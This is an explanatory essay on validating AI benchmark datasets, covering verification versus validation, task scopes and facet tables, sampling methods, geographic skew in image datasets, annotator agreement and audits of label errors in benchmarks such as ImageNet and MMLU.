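# Validating a benchmark dataset: does it represent the task it is named after?

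## What it means to verify a dataset and to validate it

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of problems with acceptable answers, which researchers use to measure how well an AI system does a task, such as translating a sentence or describing a photograph. The dataset is usually named after the task, and people treat a score on the dataset as a score on the task. This is justified only if the problems are a fair sample of the task. Checking that every answer is right does not show that the sample is fair, and the field has much better methods for checking answers than for judging the sample.

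*Targeting the Benchmark* (David Schlangen, 2020) illustrates the difference between verifying a dataset and validating it with an imagined dataset that contains only photographs of giraffes, each with an accurate sentence describing it. Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, writes that these pairs would arguably be a poor example of the general task of image description, though perhaps a good one of "giraffe image description". A reviewer could check every pair without finding a mistake. Yet because the dataset has no photographs of other subjects, a system with a near-perfect score on it might be hopeless with a photograph of a kitchen, and a system that answered "a giraffe stands near some trees" every time would probably do quite well.

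### Tasks, descriptions and examples

*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) formally defines a task as having four parts: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a mapping L from each input to an output, and a task description to which the mapping conforms. The definition also requires the inputs or outputs to contain language, because that is Schlangen's subject, but the argument about validity does not depend on this requirement.

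The task description defines in words what counts as doing the task, for instance "describe this image". Schlangen calls it the task's intension. It is typically informal and relies on notions such as "translation" or "is true of" that it leaves unexplained.

A dataset specifies the task in a different way, by showing instances of it. It is a set of pairs

X = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)},

and the assumption behind it is that y = L(x) for every pair (x, y) in X. Each pair is an example.

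The equation is too strict for a task like image description. A function gives one output per input, which suits arithmetic, but a photograph has thousands of acceptable descriptions. L(x) can instead be read as the set of all acceptable outputs for x, so the condition on a pair becomes y ∈ L(x). Some benchmarks store a scoring rule instead of an answer, such as a set of tests that a computer program has to pass. An example is then a problem with its rule, and it is correct if the rule accepts the outputs in L(x) and rejects all others.

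Nobody can write down the mapping L in full for image description, so people use a short description of the task and a dataset meant to stand in for L. Verifying the dataset means checking that each example's output is correct under the task description. Validating it means arguing, with evidence, that the examples together represent the task.

### Why correct examples do not add up to a valid dataset

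Suppose a team has verified 10,000 photographs with captions, drawn so widely that everyone accepts the set as a sample of image description. Forty of the photographs show giraffes. If the team deletes the other 9,960 pairs, the remaining forty are still correct, so the smaller dataset also passes verification, even though it does not represent image description. Every other subset passes too, down to a single pair. A check that looks at one pair at a time gives the same result for a pair whichever dataset it is in, so it cannot distinguish the representative dataset from the giraffe dataset.

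Verifying a dataset X means checking that y ∈ L(x) for all (x, y) in X, which is a claim only about the examples in X. Validation concerns how X relates to all the inputs that the task allows, nearly all of which are not in X.

Reviewers could record the subject of each photograph as they check it, and they would soon notice that every one showed a giraffe. Methods for measuring coverage work much like this. But the tally describes the whole set, and reviewers can't use it to judge whether the set represents the task until they know what share of the task's images show giraffes. That number has to come from outside the dataset, perhaps from a survey of the images people want descriptions of, or from a decision about what the task is for.

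Splitting the dataset does not help validate it either. Researchers often train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. A good score on the rest shows that the model has learned something beyond the particular pairs it trained on, but if the whole dataset covers only giraffes, a random tenth of it will also cover only giraffes.

One kind of exception is a task small enough for a dataset to contain every input. Adding two single-digit numbers has exactly 100 possible inputs, so a reviewer who verifies all 100, and knows that 100 is the full number, can be sure that nothing is left out. Schlangen makes a similar point about simulated environments, the software worlds in which an agent acts and receives a response. A simulator for chess or Go can reproduce the whole game, but a simulated house can only approximate a house, partly because the body of the agent moving through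 it arguably belongs to the environment as well. Most tasks that people build benchmarks for can likewise only be approximated.

A dataset can pass or fail either check independently of the other, which gives four cases for a dataset with the name "image description":

| | Represents image description | Does not represent image description |
|---|---|---|
| **Every caption is correct** | Photographs from across the subjects, settings and styles that the task takes in, with accurate captions | Giraffe photographs with accurate captions |
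| **Some captions are wrong** | The same wide range of photographs, but a few captions belong to a different picture | Giraffe photographs from zoo websites, where some of the "captions" are opening hours |

The bottom-left case holds while the errors are few and scattered. A photograph with the wrong caption is not an instance of the task, so a dataset full of such pairs could hardly represent it. If the errors cluster, cleaning the dataset can make it less valid. Suppose nearly all the wrong captions belong to night scenes, because annotators could not see what was in them. A team that removes every bad pair will remove the night scenes too, leaving a dataset that is fully verified but narrower than the original.

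### Valid for which task?

If the giraffe dataset were called "giraffe image description", its lack of kitchens would no longer be a flaw. It might still have other flaws, since forty photographs from one zoo on one sunny afternoon would be a poor sample even of giraffe pictures. A dataset can therefore be called valid only for a particular task description, and people who understand that description differently will disagree about the same dataset.

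*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) discusses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, takes its sentences from a single genre of text. The makers of a later dataset, MNLI, considered this too narrow to test the task properly and collected sentences from several genres. Subramonian and colleagues count this as a disagreement about the task itself, because the makers of MNLI thought that inference includes coping with different kinds of text. A researcher who did not think so could be content with SNLI, even while agreeing with them on all the facts about both datasets.

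Such disagreement seems to be common. The same researchers asked 46 practitioners, most of them academics, to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines each of eight language tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6. No task got a 6 from everyone, and ratings for natural language inference and sentiment analysis (judging the feeling a text expresses) ranged from 2 to 6. The sample was small, and the survey recorded impressions of clarity without comparing the definitions people had in mind, but such a wide range would be surprising if they shared a definition of each task.

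A dataset can also change how people define the task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of questions about given passages, arguably changed what practitioners meant by "question answering", from open-ended searching for information to something closer to a reading comprehension test. If so, a dataset can become more valid with no change to its contents, because practitioners have narrowed their definition of the task to match it. That is a poor way to get a valid dataset, and a reason to write down the task description before collecting data.

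### From the dataset to the task, and from the task to an ability

People usually take a good score on image description as a sign that a system understands images, or can reason about what it sees. That claim holds only if the dataset represents the task and the task requires the ability. The giraffe example shows how the first condition can fail. Even if the photographs and captions represented image description perfectly, it would still be an open question whether describing images well requires, say, spatial reasoning. Adding more photographs would not settle that. It takes an argument about what the task demands, which Schlangen finds that benchmark authors mostly leave implicit.

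The link between dataset and task is easy to confuse with the link between task and ability, because the same word often names all three. The fixes differ. If a dataset represents its task poorly, it needs different data or a different name, though the task itself may be good. If the task doesn't measure the ability well, the builders may need a different task. Validating a dataset here means checking only how well it represents its task.

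Psychologists who design tests have long worked on both links, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Content validity is the degree to which a test represents all the parts of what it is meant to measure. A depression questionnaire that asks about mood but never about behaviour lacks it, as does the giraffe dataset. Construct validity is broader. It is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, which is the psychologists' term for what the test is meant to measure. The construct is often something nobody can observe directly, such as verbal ability.

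Older textbooks treated these as separate kinds of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued instead that evidence about a test's content is one part of a single overall judgement about what its scores mean. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of the scores, not to the test. This fits the giraffe case, where the same pairs support one reading of a score and fail to support another.

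Messick names two main ways an assessment can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam is written in such difficult prose that poor readers who know the history lose marks. It can also make a test too easy, as when the format of a question gives away the answer, or when some people taking a reading test already know the passage. The equivalent for an AI system is contamination, where its training data included the test examples or their answers.

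According to Messick, both threats are present in every assessment, so the useful question is how large each one is. The giraffe dataset plainly suffers from underrepresentation. It may also suffer from irrelevant variance, because if most of its captions follow one pattern, a system earns points for learning that pattern regardless of what it can see.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. One might well treat this skill as a distortion in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American standards for mathematics teaching defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it. Similarly, whether fluent prose should raise a score for image description depends on what the task description covers.

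### Where the two words come from

The distinction between verifying and validating a dataset comes from engineering. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product can meet each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA tells engineers to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?" and to validate under realistic conditions with typical users in mind.

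The software engineer Barry Boehm (1979) had already argued in *Software Engineering* that engineers who correctly implement an arbitrary specification have not done their whole job, because they also have to make sure that the specification describes something useful. He gives two examples that look a lot like giraffe datasets. One project built an order-processing system with exemplary programming technique but spent too little effort on defining what the whole system should do, and the result was more frustrating and error-prone than the cumbersome manual process it replaced. Another team built a well-structured real-time system that could not keep up with the user's actual workload, a problem that an early study of that workload would have exposed. The team had, in effect, never compared its work with the target distribution, the mix of cases that would occur in use.

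The best-known version of the contrast is a pair of questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, presents the questions beside formal definitions from a 1984 article by Boehm. The formal definition of validation is a check, at the end of development, that the software complies with its requirements. That sounds much like verification, so the questions distinguish the two more clearly than the definitions do.

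Engineers have often ignored the distinction between verification and validation. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin *veritas* (truth) and "validation" to *valere* (to be worth), but reports that software practitioners no longer tried to separate the two activities and ran them as one.

Dataset papers also blur the two words, which can mislead readers. When a paper describes a dataset as "human-validated", it usually means that people verified it by checking that each example was correct, as with the label "human-validated" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. This is useful, but it is no evidence that the examples represent the task. Readers can tell which was done by looking up what the annotators did. If each annotator saw a single problem with its answer and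 judged whether the answer was right, they verified the dataset. Validation would require someone to compare the make-up of the whole set with something outside it.

Verification of datasets has standard methods, mostly for controlling annotators' work and measuring how far they agree. Schlangen calls validation "a less formalised process", and a comparison with engineering suggests why. Engineers can validate a product against a document that describes how its users will operate it, but the builder of a benchmark often has only a three-word task description. In practice, validation means writing a task description detailed enough to compare a dataset with, drawing examples to match it, checking them, measuring how much of the task they cover, testing whether a model can solve them without doing the task, and comparing scores with those on a second dataset. The description comes first because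 all the later steps refer back to it.

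## Defining the task and drawing examples from it

"Describe this image" is too vague a task description to check a dataset against. It doesn't specify whether a bar chart counts as an image, whether the word "giraffe" counts as a description, or what share of the images should show animals. Builders need to settle these points in writing before they collect any data. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) gives the same order, first defining a domain and then selecting items from it systematically.

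### What the scope should settle

In *Validity evidence based on test content* (2014), Sireci and Faulkner-Bond divide content validity into four parts: how the testers define the domain, how fully the items represent it, whether each item is relevant to it, and whether the testers built the test by a sound process. Testers acknowledge in the definition any part of the domain they cannot measure, and they ask independent experts whether the definition matches the field's understanding of the subject.

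A benchmark's written scope defines what counts as an instance, what the task excludes, which facets (the dimensions along which instances differ) matter, and how often each kind of instance should occur. USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, the outline for the first licensing exam American doctors take, is a good model. It gives each organ system a range, such as 7–11% of the questions for the cardiovascular system and 11–15% for the respiratory and renal systems. The examiners also divide the same questions by what a physician has to do (60–70% apply scientific concepts, 20–25% ask for a diagnosis) and by discipline. The lower ends of the discipline ranges add up to 135%, so some questions must count under more than one discipline.

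A scope for image description could start like this: an instance is a photograph with a stated purpose, plus a description of one to three English sentences that serves the purpose. Drawings, charts, screenshots and medical scans are out. The facets might look like this:

| Facet | Kinds of instance, with their share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| Subject | People 30–40%; household objects and food 20–30%; streets and buildings 15–20%; landscapes 10–15%; animals 5–10% |
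| Setting | Indoors 45–55%; outdoors by day 35–40%; outdoors at night 10–15% |
| Region | Asia 55–60%; Africa 17–21%; Europe 8–10%; Latin America and the Caribbean 7–9%; North America and Oceania 4–6% |
| Image quality | Sharp and well lit 60–70%; blurred, dark or badly framed 30–40% |
| Purpose of the description | To tell a blind person what is there 50–60%; to make the photograph searchable 25–30%; to accompany it in print 15–20% |

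The regional shares roughly follow world population. The other shares are made up for illustration, and a real team would have to justify each one. Under this plan, the giraffe dataset would supply part of one kind of subject, which makes up at most a tenth of the whole.

Unlike the other facets, purpose changes which outputs are acceptable. The description "A bus at a stop" may be fine for a search index, but a blind person who photographs an approaching bus probably wants its number. Since the acceptable descriptions of the same photograph depend on the purpose, the purpose has to be part of the input.

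A dataset can meet the target in every row of the table and still have a bad mix. For example, every photograph from Africa could be blurred. The table allows 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 450 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 examples spread evenly over them would have about 22 in each, too few to conclude much about any one combination. Builders therefore have to specify the few combinations they care about, such as region with image quality, and leave the rest to chance.

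Builders also have to leave most facets out, since photographs differ in endless ways, including camera brand. A facet should get a row if a system could plausibly do much better on some of its kinds than on others, or if the acceptable outputs differ. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, call representation a trade-off between completeness and cost, in which builders assume some kinds of generalisation and test others. They suggest testing variations that people mostly handle well and models often don't, such as extra digits in the numbers of a maths problem.

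For benchmarks of professional work, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose recording the activity, the conditions under which the system does it, the product it must produce, and the part of that product that the score checks. Builders easily forget the last of these. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the system has to upload a list of users. Six tests check that its script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Hua and colleagues also warn that a benchmark named after a whole profession may sample only a small fraction of its work.

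### Where the proportions come from

Builders can take the shares in a facet table from records of real use, statistics about work, a theory of the subject, or expert judgement. Each source gives a different target distribution.

Logs of real use are the most direct evidence of what people want from a system. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions that people had put to language models. The benchmarks concentrated on science and on looking up facts, while users wanted broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. People asked each other questions very similar to those they asked models, which suggests that benchmark builders without logs could use a public forum instead.

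Logs miss some users and uses, though. In the climate comparison, the people who agreed to share their conversations may have been unusual, and most of the data was in English. Logs also leave out anyone who tried a system once, got a useless answer and gave up. They are less suited to showing what AI could do next year. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, call usage data a lagging indicator of economic impact, because technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread.

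Patwardhan and colleagues used economic statistics to choose the occupations in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. This gave 44 occupations, for which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues also listed what they left out, including manual work, tasks that need proprietary software, and communication between people.

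Official statistics are public, and benchmark builders cannot easily adjust them to fit the data they already have. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. The benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. By its estimates, management work is 88% digital and legal work is 70% digital, yet they accounted for 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. But job statistics are a poor guide to unpaid tasks, such as helping a child with homework, and American job shares may not suit a benchmark for India.

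A theory can cover kinds of examples that rarely appear in logs. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) generates questions from professional practice guidelines at several levels of cognitive depth taken from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification long used in education. Each combination of practice and level has a reason to be included, but the taxonomy doesn't determine how many questions should test recall and how many should test analysis.

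Experts can supply the shares and weigh importance as well as frequency. A rare emergency may deserve more questions in a medical exam than its share of patients would suggest. But the result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts for a study of test content, but ten experts from one country may all overlook the same things.

Different users can rightly choose different targets. Suppose a system describes 90% of sharp photographs acceptably but only 50% of blurred ones. If 40% of the photographs that blind users send to an app are blurred, the system's expected score on them is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. For a newspaper archive in which 2% of photographs are blurred, it is about 89%. Both scores are correct, so a benchmark that reports only one of them will mislead the users it doesn't fit.

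GDPval is a real example of this. Its public subset has five tasks for each occupation, so a plain average gives every occupation the same weight, about 2.3%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, instead weights each sector by its share of GDP and divides that share among the sector's occupations by employment. It leaves out wages so that highly paid occupations do not gain extra influence. Under this weighting, sales and management count the most. As *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) puts it, benchmark choices "encode judgments about what matters". Later users can reweight the examples to reflect their own judgement, but only if the dataset contains some examples of every kind they care about.

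### Drawing the examples

After defining the scope, a benchmark's builders have to find examples. *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), distinguishes random, targeted, criterion and convenience sampling, and recommends random or stratified sampling.

Random sampling selects items by chance from a defined pool. This keeps the builders' preferences out of the selection, but some tasks have no such pool. Nobody has a list, for example, of all the photographs that people might want described. A random sample can also miss rare kinds of instance. If a kind makes up 1% of the task, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of it.

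Stratified sampling helps builders include rare kinds of example. They divide the pool by facet and draw a set number from each part, which is the natural way to fill a facet table, but they can only draw what the pool contains. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark for working out where a photograph comes from, stratified one of its image sets to make it more geographically diverse. Even so, 52% of the images came from Europe, because the street-photography platforms that supplied the pool hold more pictures from there.

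In targeted sampling, builders identify the parts of the task and choose items to cover them. For example, a team that wants to test summaries of conflicting reports might gather news sources with differing opinions. The dataset then covers only what the builders consider part of the task. In criterion sampling, builders keep the items that meet a rule. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions about research literature that builders made from recent machine learning articles. Such a rule is harmless as long as the dataset's name or scope includes it. In convenience sampling, builders take whatever items are easy to get, without comparing them with the task.

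### How a dataset ends up narrower than its name

A single source is the simplest cause. Even a perfectly random draw from SNLI's one genre of text would contain no others.

Reused datasets carry over choices that someone made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which is sensible in an exam about mathematical ideas. But a high score on a benchmark that reuses the questions is no evidence about problems with large numbers, where Bean and colleagues say language models struggle. Models have improved a great deal since, but AIME scores could not show whether this weakness has gone. The same researchers grant that reuse has benefits too, because repeated work on a dataset improves it. However, reuse also reduces the range of tasks across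 benchmarks and increases contamination.

The wording of collection instructions also affects which examples a dataset contains. If builders ask annotators to describe "the main object" in each photograph, they will get few descriptions of landscapes or crowds. Problem writers for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, received a varied set of prompts to start from, which was meant to prevent this kind of narrowing.

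Filtering examples after collection can make a benchmark less representative of its task. Benchmark builders prefer examples that a program can score. SWE-bench, for instance, keeps only software repairs that came with tests. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmark tasks came from areas with clear instructions and easily checked results, and they suspect that this preference explains much of the skew. Their data do not establish why builders chose those areas, but the explanation is plausible because a correct program is much easier to recognise than a good management decision.

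### Skewed geography in image datasets

Several of these causes act together in image collections. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated where the pictures in two standard datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. Of the pictures they could locate, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In each dataset, only 1% came from China and about 2% from India, which together had more than a third of the world's people. The researchers could locate only part of each dataset (about 2 million of 9 million pictures in Open Images), so the exact shares are uncertain, but only very large location errors could explain a gap of this size.

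Shankar and colleagues then asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own community that matched the datasets' labels. A classifier trained on ImageNet often misclassified the bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail. The helpers struggled to find any local picture for some labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position, which suggests that the list of labels was partly American. Shankar and colleagues add that they collected their test pictures through web search and image classifiers, so pictures that such tools fail to recognise may be missing there too.

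*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the skew to the search terms. Dataset builders typically searched for pictures tagged with words from an English list. Searches for the same thing in Hindi returned visibly different pictures. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States.

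The skew has persisted in newer and much larger collections. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer the country from English captions of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and kitchens, in three web-scale datasets. Of the captions with an identifiable country, 48.0% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). In Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%, which supports DeVries and colleagues' explanation. More than half of the captions mentioned no place, and those images may be distributed differently across countries. The three datasets are for training, not benchmarking, but benchmark builders who take test images from the web will start from a similar pool.

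Adding photographs from poorer countries may not be enough if the labels don't fit them. In Dollar Street, the label "refrigerator" covers clay pots and cooler boxes. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, estimated that 38.25% of Dollar Street's labels do not match the object in the picture, although they relied on AI models to identify the objects and mismatches. When they labelled pictures by function ("object used for sleeping" in place of "bed"), the gap between rich and poor homes in how well the CLIP model matched pictures to text shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. Labelling by function partly changes the task from naming an object to recognising its use, and the written scope should include that change. Better models alone do not seem to close the gap. *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how image models will do on unfamiliar data, reports that the models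 it rates highest improve accuracy for every income group on Dollar Street, but by more for richer households.

Generating pictures may not make up for a shortage of real ones from some region. Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early image generator, for 250 pictures of each thing in each country. The results looked fairly realistic, but they covered almost none of the range of the real pictures, which were on average 2.7 times as diverse. Newer generators may do better. Generated text carries the same risk. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), test items that models write may fail to capture what the test is meant to measure, and researchers rarely check. If a team expands 40 giraffe captions into 10,000, scores look more precise, but the new captions add no other animal.

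### What benchmark builders do in practice

Bean and colleagues' review is the best available evidence of how often builders take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018–2024 for three of them and 2020–2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and anything published after 2024.

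One reviewer coded each paper, and a second independently coded a random sample of 46. The table shows the main results and how well the two reviewers agreed. Kappa measures that agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | 48.8% | 0.32 |
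| Samples randomly, at least in part | 17.1% | 37.8% | 0.12 |
| Samples by convenience, at least in part | 39.3% (or 27.0%) | 37.8% | 0.12 |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | 54.2% | 0.56 |
| Offers evidence of its validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.31 |

Average agreement over all 30 questions was 68.1%, with a kappa of 0.52, but it was lower on most of the questions relevant here. Reviewers agreed on whether a definition exists for only 53.7% of papers, while two reviewers who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66%. The sampling question was one of the least reliable in the review. Both sampling rows show the agreement on that single question, measured as the average overlap between the methods each reviewer ticked. The shares are best treated as rough estimates.

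The figure for convenience sampling is also inconsistent. Bean and colleagues first write that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and that "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, or 39.3% altogether. Later they write that 27.0% used convenience sampling, as though that were the total.

The other shares are more consistent with a total of 39.3% for convenience sampling than with 27.0%. Benchmarks that used a single method make up 47.6% (17.5% targeted, 10.8% criterion, 7.0% random and 12.3% convenience), so the other 52.4% mixed methods. Each of those used at least two, so their uses must add up to at least 104.8 points. Targeted, criterion and random sampling account for 83.2 of those points, which leaves at least 21.6 for convenience sampling. A total of 27.0% would leave only 14.7 after subtracting the 12.3% that used convenience sampling alone. The 27.0% figure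 could be right only if reviewers recorded no method for at least about 3.5% of benchmarks. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* also gives the total as about 39%.

Two other figures also need care. The paper's appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would put the contested share slightly above half instead of slightly below. The recommendations give 38.2% as the share that reuse data from benchmarks or human exams, which seems inconsistent with 42.6% for benchmarks alone.

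The figures are approximate, but they suggest that few benchmark builders define a scope and then sample from it. Of the benchmarks, 33.6% relied on a single source, and 7.7% took all their items from one other benchmark. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. The count of 53.4% that offered evidence of validity is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of another benchmark for something similar.

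## Checking that each example is correct

After drawing the examples, builders have to check that each one is correct under the task description. Usually they write guidelines, have several annotators judge every example independently, measure how much the annotators agree, have someone settle the disputes, and have fresh reviewers audit a random sample of the result. Builders of some well-known benchmarks skipped some of these steps, and later audits found many wrong answers in their datasets.

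### Guidelines, independent judgements and adjudication

Guidelines turn the task description into an instruction that annotators can follow. In Schlangen's example, natural language inference might be described as "classification of entailment relations between sentence pairs", which would mean little to most annotators. Under his instruction, they judge, in effect, whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. The word "normally" means that B does not have to follow with certainty.

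Guidelines can also set the order of the checks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) does this for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. An annotator first decides whether the question is clear and complete, then whether the answer options are clear. After that, the annotator looks for the right answer and records whether no option is right, several are right, or the stored answer is wrong. This order saves effort because an annotator can't determine the answer to an incomplete question. For example, one econometrics question in MMLU asks about "equation 16" without including it.

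At least two people should judge each example without seeing each other's answers and, ideally, without seeing the stored answer, because an annotator who sees it first is likely to look for reasons why it is right. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked cases in which the builders had edited one piece of evidence bearing on a decision. The reviewers could not see the expected result, the models' judgements or each other's answers, and they learned the purpose of each edit only after making a first judgement.

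The reviewers then discussed their disagreements, settled them by rereading the text and the instructions, and wrote down their reasons. If many of the recorded disputes have the same cause, the guidelines probably need a new rule, and the annotators have to recheck the examples they have already judged.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who both accept most examples will agree often even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 examples is correct:

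| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 60 | 10 |
| **First annotator: no** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 examples, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Each says yes 70% of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of examples and both say no on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

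κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa can look surprisingly low when nearly all the examples are good, as is usual in verification. If, of 100 examples, both annotators accept 94, both reject 2, and each alone rejects 2 more, they agree 96% of the time but kappa is only 0.48. The low kappa is informative because the purpose is to find bad examples, and the annotators agree on only two of the six that either of them rejects.

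Agreement also varies with the subject. When three of Gema and colleagues' annotators judged the same questions, their kappa for whether a question contained an error was 1.0 in formal logic, where people can prove an answer, and 0.64 in human sexuality. But a high kappa does not show that the annotators are right, because two people who rely on the same outdated textbook can agree on the same wrong answers.

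### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers who took no part in the annotation can estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample. If they find 10 errors in 200 examples, the estimated error rate p is 5%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it, with n = 200 and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 2.7% to 9%, or roughly 270 to 900 wrong examples in a dataset of 10,000. An audit four times as large with the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 3.7% to 6.7%.

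A dataset can contain errors even if an audit of a sample finds none. If n independent examples are checked and no errors are found, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method for generating variants of maths problems. Its expert audit of 209 variants found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.4%. But variants from the same family share the program that computes their answers, so a fault in the program would affect all of them. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

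Auditing a sample gives an estimate of the error rate, but builders can correct only the errors that reviewers find. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, reviewers sampled 400 of 6,913 pairs of cases and found that the edit was faithful in 389 of them. The builders corrected these errors, but at the same rate of 2.75%, about 180 of the unsampled pairs would also contain an error. The reviewers also assumed that the original labels were correct, so the audit did not test them.

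### How wrong answers change scores

If a fraction e of the stored answers are wrong, a system that always gives the right answer will score only 1 − e. Any other system scores

(1 − e) × a + e × b,

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and b is how often it happens to give the wrong stored answer on the others.

Suppose 10% of the stored answers are wrong. System A gets 96% of the other questions right and matches 5% of the wrong answers. System B gets only 92% of the other questions right, but matches 60% of the wrong answers because the test was in its training data. A scores 86.9% and B scores 88.8%, so the weaker system ranks first.

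Wrong answers in the benchmark can reverse a ranking in this way only when the systems are close. If 10% of the answers are wrong, they can change the difference between two scores by at most 10 points, enough to cancel a gap of up to about 11 points on the questions with correct answers. They could not cancel the gap between a system that gets 40% right and one that gets 70% right. The same errors matter more as models improve and their scores bunch near the top.

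### What audits have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose label seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged example (or a sample of them, for the two largest datasets). The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. About half of the flagged labels were errors, which implied an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

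These figures are lower bounds because they count only errors among the examples the algorithm flagged. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would raise the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. But in more than half of those cases, two labels fitted the picture equally well, so it is debatable whether to call them errors.

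Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking changed drastically when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at mislabelled pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. The choice of pictures may also explain part of the reversal, because the corrected label was always the one preferred by the model used to flag likely errors. For ImageNet that model was a ResNet-50, so similar models had an advantage.

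Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions, and in 57% of the virology questions. After weighting the results by subject size, they estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark.

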